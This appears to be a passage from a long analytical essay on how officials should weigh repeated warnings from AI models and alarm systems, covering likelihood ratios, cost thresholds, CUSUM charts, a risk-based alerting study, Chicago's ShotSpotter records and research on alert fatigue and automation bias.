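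Suppose the documents of 80% of failing homes and 10% of sound ones contain something that makes the model issue a warning in 95% of runs. For all other homes, the model issues a warning in 1% of runs. A single warning then has a likelihood ratio of 7.3 and raises the probability of failure from 2% to 13%. Five warnings in five runs have a combined likelihood ratio of 8.0 and raise the probability from 2% to 14%. An inspector who treated the runs as independent would multiply the odds of failure by 7.3 five times and get a probability of 99.8%.

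Extra runs do help to rule out flukes. If only one of the five runs produces a warning, the likelihood ratio is 0.22 and the probability falls to about 0.5%. An inspector who keeps asking until she gets a warning, and then reports only that one, makes a problem look more likely when the full set of runs makes it less likely.

A different company's model would probably be less dependent on the first, but it would read the same complaints and may have been trained on much of the same text. New documents are likely to add more evidence than further runs on the same complaints.

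### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

A probability does not settle what an official should do. Suppose an inspection costs £2,000, and inspecting a home that would otherwise fail avoids an average loss of £50,000. The average allows for inspections that miss the problem. If *p* is the probability of failure, an inspection pays when:

*p* × £50,000 > £2,000, or *p* > 4%

A home with one flag has a 14% probability of being unsound, so a £2,000 inspection avoids an expected loss of £7,000. Inspecting all 1,140 flagged homes would cost £2.3 million and avoid losses of £8 million, although 980 of them would be sound.

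| Evidence about the home | Probability of failure | Expected loss avoided by a visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | £1,000 |
| One flag | 14% | £7,000 |
| Two flags, same data | 15% | £7,400 |
| Two independent flags | 57% | £28,300 |
| Flag, then clean inspection | 4.7% | £2,300 |
| Flag, clean inspection, flag from same data | 4.9% | £2,500 |
| Flag, clean inspection, fresh independent flag | 28% | £14,100 |

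On these figures, even a cleared home is only just worth visiting again. But a second inspection that uses the same methods may miss the same problem. If that halves the avoidable loss to £25,000, the threshold for acting rises to 8%. The inspectorate should then go back after a warning based on new data, but not after one that reuses the old data.

In the July decision about home 4417, the official estimated a 5% chance of failure and the model estimated 19%. Both figures are above the 4% threshold, so at these costs a visit was worthwhile even if the official was right.

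If inspectors have time for only 700 visits, a chance of failing above 4% is no longer enough to justify a visit, and they should start with the homes where a visit would avoid the largest expected loss. A second independent flag then matters a lot because it moves a home up the list. Cheaper responses have their own thresholds. For example, a £20 phone call that avoids an average loss of £1,000 at a failing home is worth making when the chance that the home is failing is above 2%.

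A visit also takes staff away from residents, and the response of some public bodies can endanger the person flagged. These harms belong on the same side of the calculation as the £2,000, and they raise the threshold.

### Whether to discount a source with many false alarms

Officials often argue about whether a source that has usually been wrong deserves less weight. One reason to discount it is that false alarms are evidence about its likelihood ratio. If the care-home model flagged 40% of sound homes instead of 10%, its likelihood ratio would be 2. One flag would then raise the probability of failure only to 3.9%, and a visit would no longer be worthwhile. A source may also have reasons to warn too often, for example if others blame it for misses but somebody else pays for unnecessary visits. And every visit to a sound home takes time that inspectors could spend elsewhere.

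The argument against this is that the share of false alarms depends on the base rate as well as the source. If an official flagged homes by tossing a coin in a district where 14% of homes fail, about 14% of his flags would be right, the same share as for the care-home model nationally. His flags would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and deserve no weight, while the model's have a ratio of 8, even though it produces just as many false alarms for each correct warning.

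An inspector who discounts a warning can also correct for the same false alarms twice. The 14% already accounts for the six in seven warnings that are wrong, so an inspector who lowers it to 5% because the model is usually wrong is repeating that correction.

In the longer term, a source that loses credibility with every false alarm also has a reason to warn less. US tornado forecasters may have started warning less after 2011, when false alarms fell slightly but detection got worse.

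Both sides accept that a source with a low likelihood ratio deserves little weight. The inspectorate should therefore compare how often the model flags failing homes with how often it flags sound ones, instead of only counting false alarms. A short run of false alarms hardly changes the estimated ratio. If most false alarms come from one group, such as homes that specialise in end-of-life care, the inspectorate should give less weight to warnings about that group without changing the weight it gives to others.

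The argument is harder to settle for rare warnings, such as warnings of war, because nobody has enough cases to estimate the ratio. The decision then depends more on the stakes. A foreign ministry could reasonably take cheap precautions in response to a weak warning from a source it distrusts, but ask for more evidence before taking an expensive or irreversible step.

### Adding up evidence over time

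The calculations so far assume that a home is either failing or sound throughout. Real homes get worse, often after years of good care, and a simple total of all the evidence would then react too slowly. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, deals with this by adding up evidence but never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + log of the latest likelihood ratio)

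Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. For the care-home model, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it adds 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8. A quarter without a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 (20% of failing homes go unflagged, against 90% of sound ones), so it subtracts 1.50. Suppose the inspectorate acts when the total passes 4:

| Quarter | Flag | Change | CUSUM total | Total without the reset |
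|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −1.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 2 | No | −1.50 | 0 | −3.01 |
| 3 | Yes | +2.08 | 2.08 | −0.93 |
| 4 | No | −1.50 | 0.58 | −2.43 |
| 5 | Yes | +2.08 | 2.66 | −0.35 |
| 6 | Yes | +2.08 | 4.73 | 1.73 |

The chart passes the line in the sixth quarter. Without the reset at zero, the two quiet quarters at the start would still lower the total. After eight quiet quarters it would be −12, and the model would have to flag the home six times in a row to bring the total above zero.

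The English maternity system applies the same idea to counts of deaths. If a unit normally expects λ deaths a month and deaths occur independently, a month with *x* deaths is 2ˣ × e^(−λ) times as probable if the rate has doubled as if it has not changed. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.693*x* − λ. Dividing by 0.693, so that each death adds 1, gives *x* − 1.44λ, which explains the 1.44 in the system's formula.

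A total of 4 does not correspond to any one probability of failure, because the chart ignores the base rate. Its line only controls how often the chart signals by chance. If the model's mistakes are independent, two flags in a row are enough to pass 4, and about 98 of the 9,800 sound homes would get two flags in any two quarters. If the model instead flags 90% of the same sound homes again in the second quarter, 882 would get two flags.

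A repeat flag that reuses the same data should add only the logarithm of 1.06, or about 0.05, and a flag that disappears should subtract 0.69. Three flags in a row then total 2.19 instead of 6.24, and the home stays well below the threshold.

### Risk-based alerting in cybersecurity

Security teams receive many more alerts than they can read, most of them false, and have been trying to combine them for years. One popular method is risk-based alerting, which practitioners proposed in 2018. Software scores all the alerts on a computer or user account together. A crashing document reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be innocent, but all three on one computer in a day could mean that somebody is stealing data.

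Companies had reported large improvements, but nobody had tested the method systematically until Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, did so at Germany's Fraunhofer institute FKIE. They built separate modules, each of which scored alerts on one assumption. They took accumulation, variety and rarity from practitioners' rules and added aperiodicity themselves:

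- Accumulation: many alerts close together suggest an attack.
- Variety: many different types of alert close together suggest an attack.
- Rarity: unusual types of alert suggest an attack.
- Aperiodicity: alerts at irregular times suggest an attack, because routine software tends to run on a schedule.

A fifth module simply used the severity level that the author of each detection rule had assigned.

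The researchers ran the modules on eight sets of alerts, with each alert labelled true or false. The sets contained between 170 and 23,116 alerts and covered periods from 11 minutes to 27 days. They came from four test networks and one real company, and every attack was simulated. True alerts made up about 0.5% of one set and 98% of another.

They measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are each module's results with its best time window, averaged over the eight sets:

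| Module | Window | Average AUROC | Sets where it beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | None | 0.72 | 6 |
| Accumulation | One minute | 0.81 | 7 |
| Variety | One hour | 0.87 | 8 |
| Rarity | One day | 0.48 | 3 |
| Aperiodicity | One day | 0.57 | 5 |
| All five combined | Mixed | 0.92 | 8 |
| All five combined, earlier alerts only | Mixed | 0.75 | 7 |

Variety did better than accumulation, as expected when warnings depend on one another. One badly configured program can trigger the same alert thousands of times, but it rarely triggers many different ones. Repetition was still useful in most sets, because an attack often causes a burst of alerts within a minute. Over a longer window, it could be badly misleading. In one set, accumulation over an hour scored 0.00, meaning it ranked every false alert above every true one.

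Rarity failed as a sign of a true alert because a rare attack can trigger many alerts. In one set, 62% of alerts came from a routine login message and were all false, while 31% came from a web-server error and were all true. The web-server errors came in two short bursts, so the module treated them as common and harmless.

Uetz and colleagues chose the weight of each module in the combined score using seven sets and tested the result on the eighth. In the set with the lowest share of true alerts, an analyst who read only the top 10% of alerts would have found 43 of the 44 true ones, compared with about 29 if she had sorted by severity. But six of the eight sets form three pairs, each recording one attack through two detection systems, so the set used for testing was often not entirely new.

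A bigger reservation is that the main results score each alert using alerts that came after it as well as before. With a one-hour window, an analyst would have to wait half an hour for the score. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the combined score fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. They describe this drop as manageable, but it removes most of the advantage. Similarly, if the care-home inspectorate judged July's flag using October's data, the result could inform a later review but would come too late for a decision in July.

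The numbers shouldn't be applied to care homes or schools. An attack can set off thousands of alerts in minutes, while a home might decline over a year and get four flags. All the true alerts in the eight sets came from only five simulated attacks, so there are far fewer independent cases than alerts. Even within cybersecurity, the results may not hold in daily use. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found that only a small share had evidence from working security teams. It cites a measurement at one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, about a fiftieth of the lowest share in any of the Fraunhofer sets.

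The inspectorate could test whether the variety of reasons for flags matters by comparing homes that had three flags for the same reason with homes that had three for different reasons, such as staffing, complaints and deaths. If the second group fails more often, officials should give more weight to the variety of reasons than to the number of flags.

### ShotSpotter in Chicago

Chicago police used repeated ShotSpotter alerts about places as a reason to stop people. ShotSpotter uses street microphones and software to pick out sounds that could be gunfire. A company employee listens to each recording and alerts the police if it sounds like a gun. In 2018 Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for the system, covering 12 police districts.

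The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, each of which led to a police response. Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them (9.1%).

The records had no outcome for 8,346 alerts (16.6%). Excluding these raises the share of alerts in which police found evidence from 9.1% to 10.9%. If police had found evidence in all 8,346, which is very unlikely, the share would be 26%. The inspector general also counted 8,379 alerts that the database marked as duplicates, because some had matching stop reports, so the 9.1% is a share of alerts, not of separate shootings.

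Stops were even harder to trace. Only 1,056 alerts (2.1%) shared an event number with a report of a police stop, and officers had recovered a gun in 152 of those cases. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but had no matching number. Some of these stops did follow an alert, but officers had filed them under a different number. The inspector general concluded that it might be impossible to decide whether the system was worth its cost until the records improved.

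The reviewers read a sample of 72 of the unmatched reports. In ten, officers gave the number of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone, even though they were not responding to a particular alert. One officer was patrolling an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications" when he searched a man in a parked car and found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who had run away and thrown a loaded pistol onto a roof. These ten reports are not enough to establish how common the practice was.

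An armed man and an unarmed man on the same corner have the same number of alerts around them, so that number doesn't help an officer tell which one is armed (the likelihood ratio is 1). At most, the alerts are evidence that the area as a whole has more guns than others, though districts without microphones would have few alerts however many shootings they had. Officers can also easily count the same evidence twice. In the case that led to the arrest, the officer listed a high-crime area, a gang war and ShotSpotter alerts as separate reasons, although all three may have reflected the same shootings.

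The digital-rights group EFF (2021) went further, arguing that courts should not let police use the alerts to show that an area has a lot of crime, because most alerts led to no evidence of a gun. That conclusion depends on treating an alert that led to no such evidence as a false alarm.

The company, now called SoundThinking, rejects that assumption in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*. It argues that the recording is evidence of gunfire, and that police may find nothing because the gunman picked up his shell casings or witnesses had left. It claims that 0.5% of alerts across all its customers were false over four years, a figure it credits to an outside analytics firm. It also says that in the same 17 months its alerts led police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to the emergency line.

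The company is right that 9.1% is a minimum for the share of alerts that correctly identified gunfire. Its own 0.5% figure is no more reliable, because the company does not explain how anyone confirmed that a gun had been fired when police found nothing. The true share of correct alerts could be anywhere in a very wide range. The inspector general's staff said they were studying operational value, not technical accuracy, and the 9.1% is useful for that purpose because it shows how often a response produced evidence.

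Police may be justified in sending a car to a gunshot alert even if few alerts lead to evidence. If one response in ten leads to evidence of a gun crime and a few of those save a life, the benefit may outweigh the police time and any harm involved in the other nine. But a response can also end in a death. In March 2021, officers responding to an alert chased and shot dead a 13-year-old, Adam Toledo. The alert was apparently correct, since *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* (Babwin, 2021) reports that authorities said another man had fired the gun minutes earlier. A low evidence rate does not justify searching somebody who happens to be nearby, even if it justifies sending a car.

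Critics often cite a second 2021 study, by lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center, as further support. The lawyers found that about 86% of police responses to ShotSpotter alerts produced no report of any crime. They used the same city database as the inspector general, and most of the same months, so their result is a useful check on the arithmetic but adds little new evidence.

Brandon Johnson campaigned for mayor on a promise not to renew the ShotSpotter contract (WBEZ, 2024), and he shut the system down in September 2024. Nine companies, including SoundThinking, have since bid to replace it. In a non-binding referendum in November 2026, more than 72% of voters supported bringing gunshot detection back (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology as Mayor Brandon Johnson*). The city council then told officials to award a contract within 30 days or explain in writing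 why they had not. During that debate, an alderman said the University of Chicago Crime Lab had estimated that ShotSpotter saved 85 lives a year (Fox Chicago, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). At the 2020–21 volume of alerts, that would be about one life for every 400 responses.

University of Chicago researchers also found that police response times fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in the areas that lost the system. They did not conclude that removing it caused the drop, and something else may have changed at the same time.

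Johnson wants a trial before the city signs another long contract. Fox Chicago's *Chicago launches public safety technology pilot two years after ShotSpotter ended* reported that when officials announced a trial, they did not say how they would measure whether it worked. The city does not own the data ShotSpotter collected, according to CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement could take 8*. A new contract could require the supplier to hand over every alert and recording, and the police could record an outcome for each alert under the same event number.

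## How officials respond to repeated warnings

An official who gets a second warning about the same home will seldom calculate a likelihood ratio. Most research on how people respond to warnings comes from medicine, where clinicians receive thousands of alerts a year and software logs every response. Researchers have studied public officials less, and have rarely studied how one person responds to a repeat of the same warning about the same case.

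### Repeated reminders in New York clinics

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million alerts that 112 doctors and nurse practitioners received between January 2010 and June 2013 at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Most were reminders, for example that a patient was due a vaccine or a diabetes test. The other 326,000 warned about drug interactions and allergies. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician received it more than once for the same patient in a year. For a typical clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats.

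Clinicians who got a higher share of repeats accepted fewer reminders. For each rise of five percentage points in that share, the acceptance rate was 10% lower in relative terms, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 18%. A quarter of clinicians had a repeat share below 16.5%, and another quarter had one above 35.1%. The estimate implies that acceptance is about a third lower at the higher of these two shares than at the lower.

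Each extra reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, but the number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. The results for drug alerts were similar but weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those alerts, so the rate could not fall much further, and the link between repeated alerts and lower acceptance could be due to chance.

Two explanations of alert fatigue predict different responses. If people get used to an alert regardless of what it contains, they should respond well to a new one at first and then less and less. If they learn that an alert rarely contains anything new, their response should depend on how informative it is. Ancker and colleagues tested the first explanation using 46 clinicians' responses to six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for people over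 65, and the drop probably came from patients who had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

A new reminder can concern a different patient each time, so it may still be informative the hundredth time it appears, whereas a repeat about the same patient is less likely to be. The results therefore fit the explanation that clinicians respond less because repeats are uninformative better than the explanation that they respond less because of exposure alone, but six reminders are too few to rule out the latter. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

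The researchers also could not establish that repeats caused the low acceptance, because they only observed the clinicians. Low acceptance can also cause repeats. Suppose two doctors each have 100 patients who come in twice a year and are due a test, and the reminder returns at the second visit only if the doctor didn't act on it at the first. One doctor always accepts 40% of reminders and the other always accepts 20%. The first doctor gets 60 repeats among 160 reminders (38%), and the second gets 80 among 180 (44%). The doctor with more repeats accepts half as large a share of reminders, although repetition has had no effect on either doctor. To find out whether repeats lower acceptance, researchers would have to hide repeats from a random group of clinicians and compare that group's response to first-time alerts with the other clinicians' response.

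The study also used repetition as a proxy for an alert's lack of information, since nobody could read more than a million alerts to judge which were useful. Some repeated alerts would have been useful, and some overrides were mistakes.

A clinician's first response to a reminder was a good predictor of her later ones. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, and 52% when they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the override rates were 99.9% and 58%. Consistency can be sensible, because a patient who refused a vaccine in March may well refuse it in May. But if inspectors behave the same way, an inspector's decision about January's flag will largely determine her response to April's and July's, even when the later flags rest on new complaints.

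Withdrawing uninformative alerts seems to help, though the usual evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before staff removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The rate could fall this much even if the pharmacists paid no more attention to any alert. For example, if they had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts and staff then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%.

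### What doctors do before they dismiss an alert

Override counts also miss much of what people mean by alert fatigue. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some no longer noticed certain alerts, and some recognised an alert from its title or colour and closed it unread. Others were tired from the effort of reading alerts and working out the right response.

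Some doctors dismissed alerts quickly but still found them useful, because a glance was enough to remind them of something. An analyst who counted overrides to measure fatigue would wrongly classify these doctors as fatigued and overlook fatigued doctors who read every alert.

Several doctors described growing used to alerts, an effect that Ancker and colleagues did not find for the six reminders they studied. Some had started to read alerts properly again after making an error or changing jobs, but one said the old habit came back once nothing had gone wrong for a while. These are the recollections of a small group of volunteers, so they can't show how common each experience is, but they suggest that an inspectorate should ask its inspectors how they read the flags as well as count how many they override.

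### Officials and wrong scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made the software calculate some scores wrongly, which allowed researchers to test whether staff notice bad advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with the correct ones. Staff changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

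The finding is encouraging because these were real decisions by experienced staff. The staff also had other information about each family, including what the caller had told them, which helps to explain how they spotted wrong scores. An inspector who knows a home only through the model's dashboard would not have such information. The researchers did not choose which calls the fault affected, and one county's experience may not apply elsewhere.

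Three Dutch experiments did not find that people follow an algorithm more than a human expert, a bias that many expect. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

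In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, regardless of its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more careful.

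These results don't rule out over-reliance, because people who trust an algorithm and an expert equally may trust both too much. The experiments also used invented cases, where a mistake harms nobody.

### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. Each participant had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

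In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

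Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45.1% and 44.4% of trials, and conclude that people were more prone to distrust AI than to over-rely on it. The numbers don't seem to support that conclusion. The public sample had 1,592 trials with AI advice, and the advice would have been right in about 800 of them. The researchers counted 718 rejections of correct advice, which would mean that people ignored it about nine times in ten. It is more likely that the count includes participants who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

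The lower rate of wrong switches among the cadets is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, and may have been more confident for good reason. Adjusting for practice scores only partly addresses this. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets also volunteered for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but accept that their data cannot prove it.

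Cadets in the experiment changed their answers more often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when its testing was described as unfinished (4.6%). For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The description did not indicate whether the advice was right in this experiment, but it could with a real model. Responding to it as the cadets did would then be useful if the description were based on the model's actual track record.

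### Correct judgements that wrong advice overturned

Experts can also abandon a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate in front of them. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a level that matters for genetic testing.

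The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate overall. But in about 7% of the AI-aided assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. With 28 experts and 20 images, this comes to about 39 of 560 assessments. The 560 include many cases where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so wrong estimates overturned more than 7% of the correct judgements they could have affected. For example, if 140 cases combined a correct expert with a wrong AI, the rate for those cases would be about 28%.

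Some of the 39 changes might have happened anyway. Tumour percentages are hard to judge by eye, and an expert who says 27% one week could say 23% two weeks later. The experts did not repeat the task without advice, so we can't tell how many changes would have happened anyway. The result is still in line with earlier medical studies, which Rosbach and colleagues say found rates of 6% to 11%.

A finer measure shows how far advice moves someone who does not adopt it completely:

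weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the official who gave home 4417 a 5% chance of failure had settled on 12% after seeing the model's 19%, he would have moved 7 of the 14 percentage points towards the model's figure, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means he ignored the model, and 1 means he adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk in which the average was 0.54. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

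The measure also shows how repetition could mislead an official who trusts the model only moderately each time. Suppose the model repeats its 19% in October from the same data, and he again moves his estimate halfway, from 12% to 15.5%. After two more repeats he will be at 18%, although he has learned nothing since July. An inspectorate could check its log for this effect by comparing officials' estimates before and after repeats that had few new inputs. None of the experiments described here tested for it.

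Doctors who use language models make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnosis, compared with 85% for the others, even though all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output.

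The researchers in that trial wrote the errors themselves to see whether doctors would catch them, so it matters less that the model is now old and that newer ones presumably make fewer mistakes. The trial was small, and it tested each doctor in a single session, so it can't show whether people become more or less careful over months of fluent briefings about the same care home.

### Time pressure

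The pathologists made half of their assessments under a time limit, and they relied more on the AI in those. They did not overturn correct judgements more often under the limit, but when they overturned one, their answers were further from the truth than without it. Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

This seems to conflict with the finding from the New York clinics, where clinicians who got more reminders per appointment accepted fewer of them. Both groups may have chosen the response that took less effort. The pathologists had to produce a number and could use the AI's, while the clinicians had a patient to see and could dismiss a reminder with one click.

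If that explanation is right, the same overworked inspector could make both errors. Because each visit adds to her workload, she would be tempted to dismiss the model's flags and to trust it when it flags nothing. She would then miss more of the 40 failing homes that the model does not flag. The West Point experiment could not detect this second error, because participants never had the chance to act on a danger that the system had missed.

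### False alarms about tornadoes

Researchers have used tornado warnings to test the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between a typical area and one with a fairly high share.

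*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they said they would take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. Most people thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their impressions were unrelated to the local record.

Both methods have weaknesses. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect deaths, such as housing quality, and statistical adjustment may not remove every difference. Survey answers may be more cautious than what people actually do when a warning comes in the middle of the night. Casualties measure what matters more directly, but the surveys cast doubt on the cry-wolf explanation, because people can hardly react to a false alarm rate they do not perceive.

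An inspector who visits a flagged home and finds nothing wrong knows first-hand that the alarm was false, and has lost a day's work to it. A cry-wolf effect is therefore more plausible among inspectors than among people who hear a siren and see no damage on their own street. The tornado figures are not a sound basis for estimating the size of that effect.

### Why a high acceptance rate does not prove automation bias

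Officials who accept a recommendation, like the Spanish police who accept about 95% of VioGén's ratings, may have reached the same conclusion alone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, therefore sort decisions by what the person would have done with and without the recommendation:

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
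|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Agrees with it | Agrees with it |
| Yielding | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Never aligned | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Contrarian | Agrees | Disagrees |

Automation bias can occur only when an official yields to a wrong recommendation. The acceptance rate combines all the decisions in which officials yielded with those in which they agreed from the start, so it can't show how many of each there were.

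A randomised trial can show how many decisions a model's recommendations improve and how many they make worse. Suppose one group of inspectors decides whether to visit each of 1,000 homes without seeing the recommendations. They agree with the model on 850 homes and make the right decision on 800. A second group, with a similar set of 1,000 homes, sees the recommendations. They agree with the model on 950 homes and make the right decision on 820. If seeing a recommendation never causes an inspector to decide against it, the recommendations changed 100 decisions. Correct decisions rose by 20, so 60 of the changes were from wrong to right and 40 were from right to wrong.

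Inspectors would have agreed with the model on 85% of homes anyway, so an auditor cannot conclude from the 95% acceptance rate alone that they rubber-stamp it. Yielding to the model did more good than harm, though the 40 bad changes are still worth investigating. The average effect of yielding is the change in correct decisions divided by the change in agreement, which here is 2 percentage points divided by 10, or 0.2.

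In Dane County's trial of a bail tool, showing the judge the tool's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it only from about 70% to 75%, so most of the agreement did not come from deference.

The same caution applies to a low acceptance rate. Doctors often have good reasons to override an alert, and an inspector may be right to dismiss most flags from a model whose flags are correct 14% of the time.

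### How responses change with experience

A person may treat a model's first warning very differently from its fiftieth. Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of a decision aid into parts that a trial can measure separately. Suppose an inspectorate tests its warnings for two years on four randomly chosen groups of inspectors. These are invented results for the eighth quarter:

| Group | Correct decisions in quarter 8 |
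|---|---|
| Never saw warnings | 70% |
| Saw warnings for the first time in quarter 8 | 80% |
| Saw warnings in every quarter | 76% |
| Saw warnings until quarter 7 but not in quarter 8 | 67% |

The immediate effect, which compares inspectors who have just started to see warnings with those who never have, is a gain of 10 percentage points. The habituation effect, which compares long-term users with new ones, is a loss of 4 points. Together they give a gain of 6 points, the overall effect of having warnings throughout, which Wang and Baiocchi call the global effect. The skilling effect compares inspectors who have just lost the warnings with those who never had them. Here it is a loss of 3 points, which suggests that inspectors have become worse at judging homes unaided.

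If a trial reported only the overall gain of 6 points, readers would not see that the benefit was shrinking. An immediate loss followed by improvement would suggest that inspectors need practice before they use the warnings on real homes. A benefit might shrink because inspectors had started to follow every warning or to ignore them all. The figures would not show which, so the inspectorate would have to look at the inspectors' decisions and talk to them.

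Evidence on whether using AI weakens people's skills is still limited. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

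Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions in papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. All of the trials exposed at least some people to the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether its effect changed with exposure or lasted after researchers removed it. Three quarters of the trials used laboratory tasks or written cases. These counts are approximate, because an AI tool found and screened the papers and one researcher checked the details it extracted.

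Even these trials do not test how people respond to repeated warnings about the same case. Wang and Baiocchi define exposure as using the same algorithm again, usually on a new case. They mention that a doctor may see one patient several times, but only as a statistical complication. A trial of repeated warnings would have to vary how often inspectors see a flag about the same home and whether each repeat contains new information.

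The proposed design starts some people on the algorithm at different times, withdraws it from others at different times, and keeps one group on it and another off it throughout. A trial lasting four quarters would need at least eight groups. In simulations where users gradually became over-reliant, the design needed about 175 participants to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each case if past exposure strongly affected behaviour, and about 3,700 if past exposure affected it weakly. For alert fatigue, it needed about 5,800 even when past exposure had a strong effect. An inspectorate with 300 inspectors could still use the design to look for habituation, but might get only a rough answer.

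Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same and recommends one definite action. Neither assumption holds for a language model that writes a different briefing each quarter and adapts to what an inspector asks. Any change in the inspector's decisions could then come from the inspector, the model or both.

### Three models of responsiveness

Raji and Liu describe mathematically how a judge's responsiveness might change. They define responsiveness as the probability that she follows a recommendation she would otherwise have disagreed with. In their treatment exposure model, it rises with the share of her cases that come with a recommendation. In their capacity constraint model, it falls as the algorithm labels more of her cases high risk, because she can't act on them all. In their low trust model, it falls as she sees more errors.

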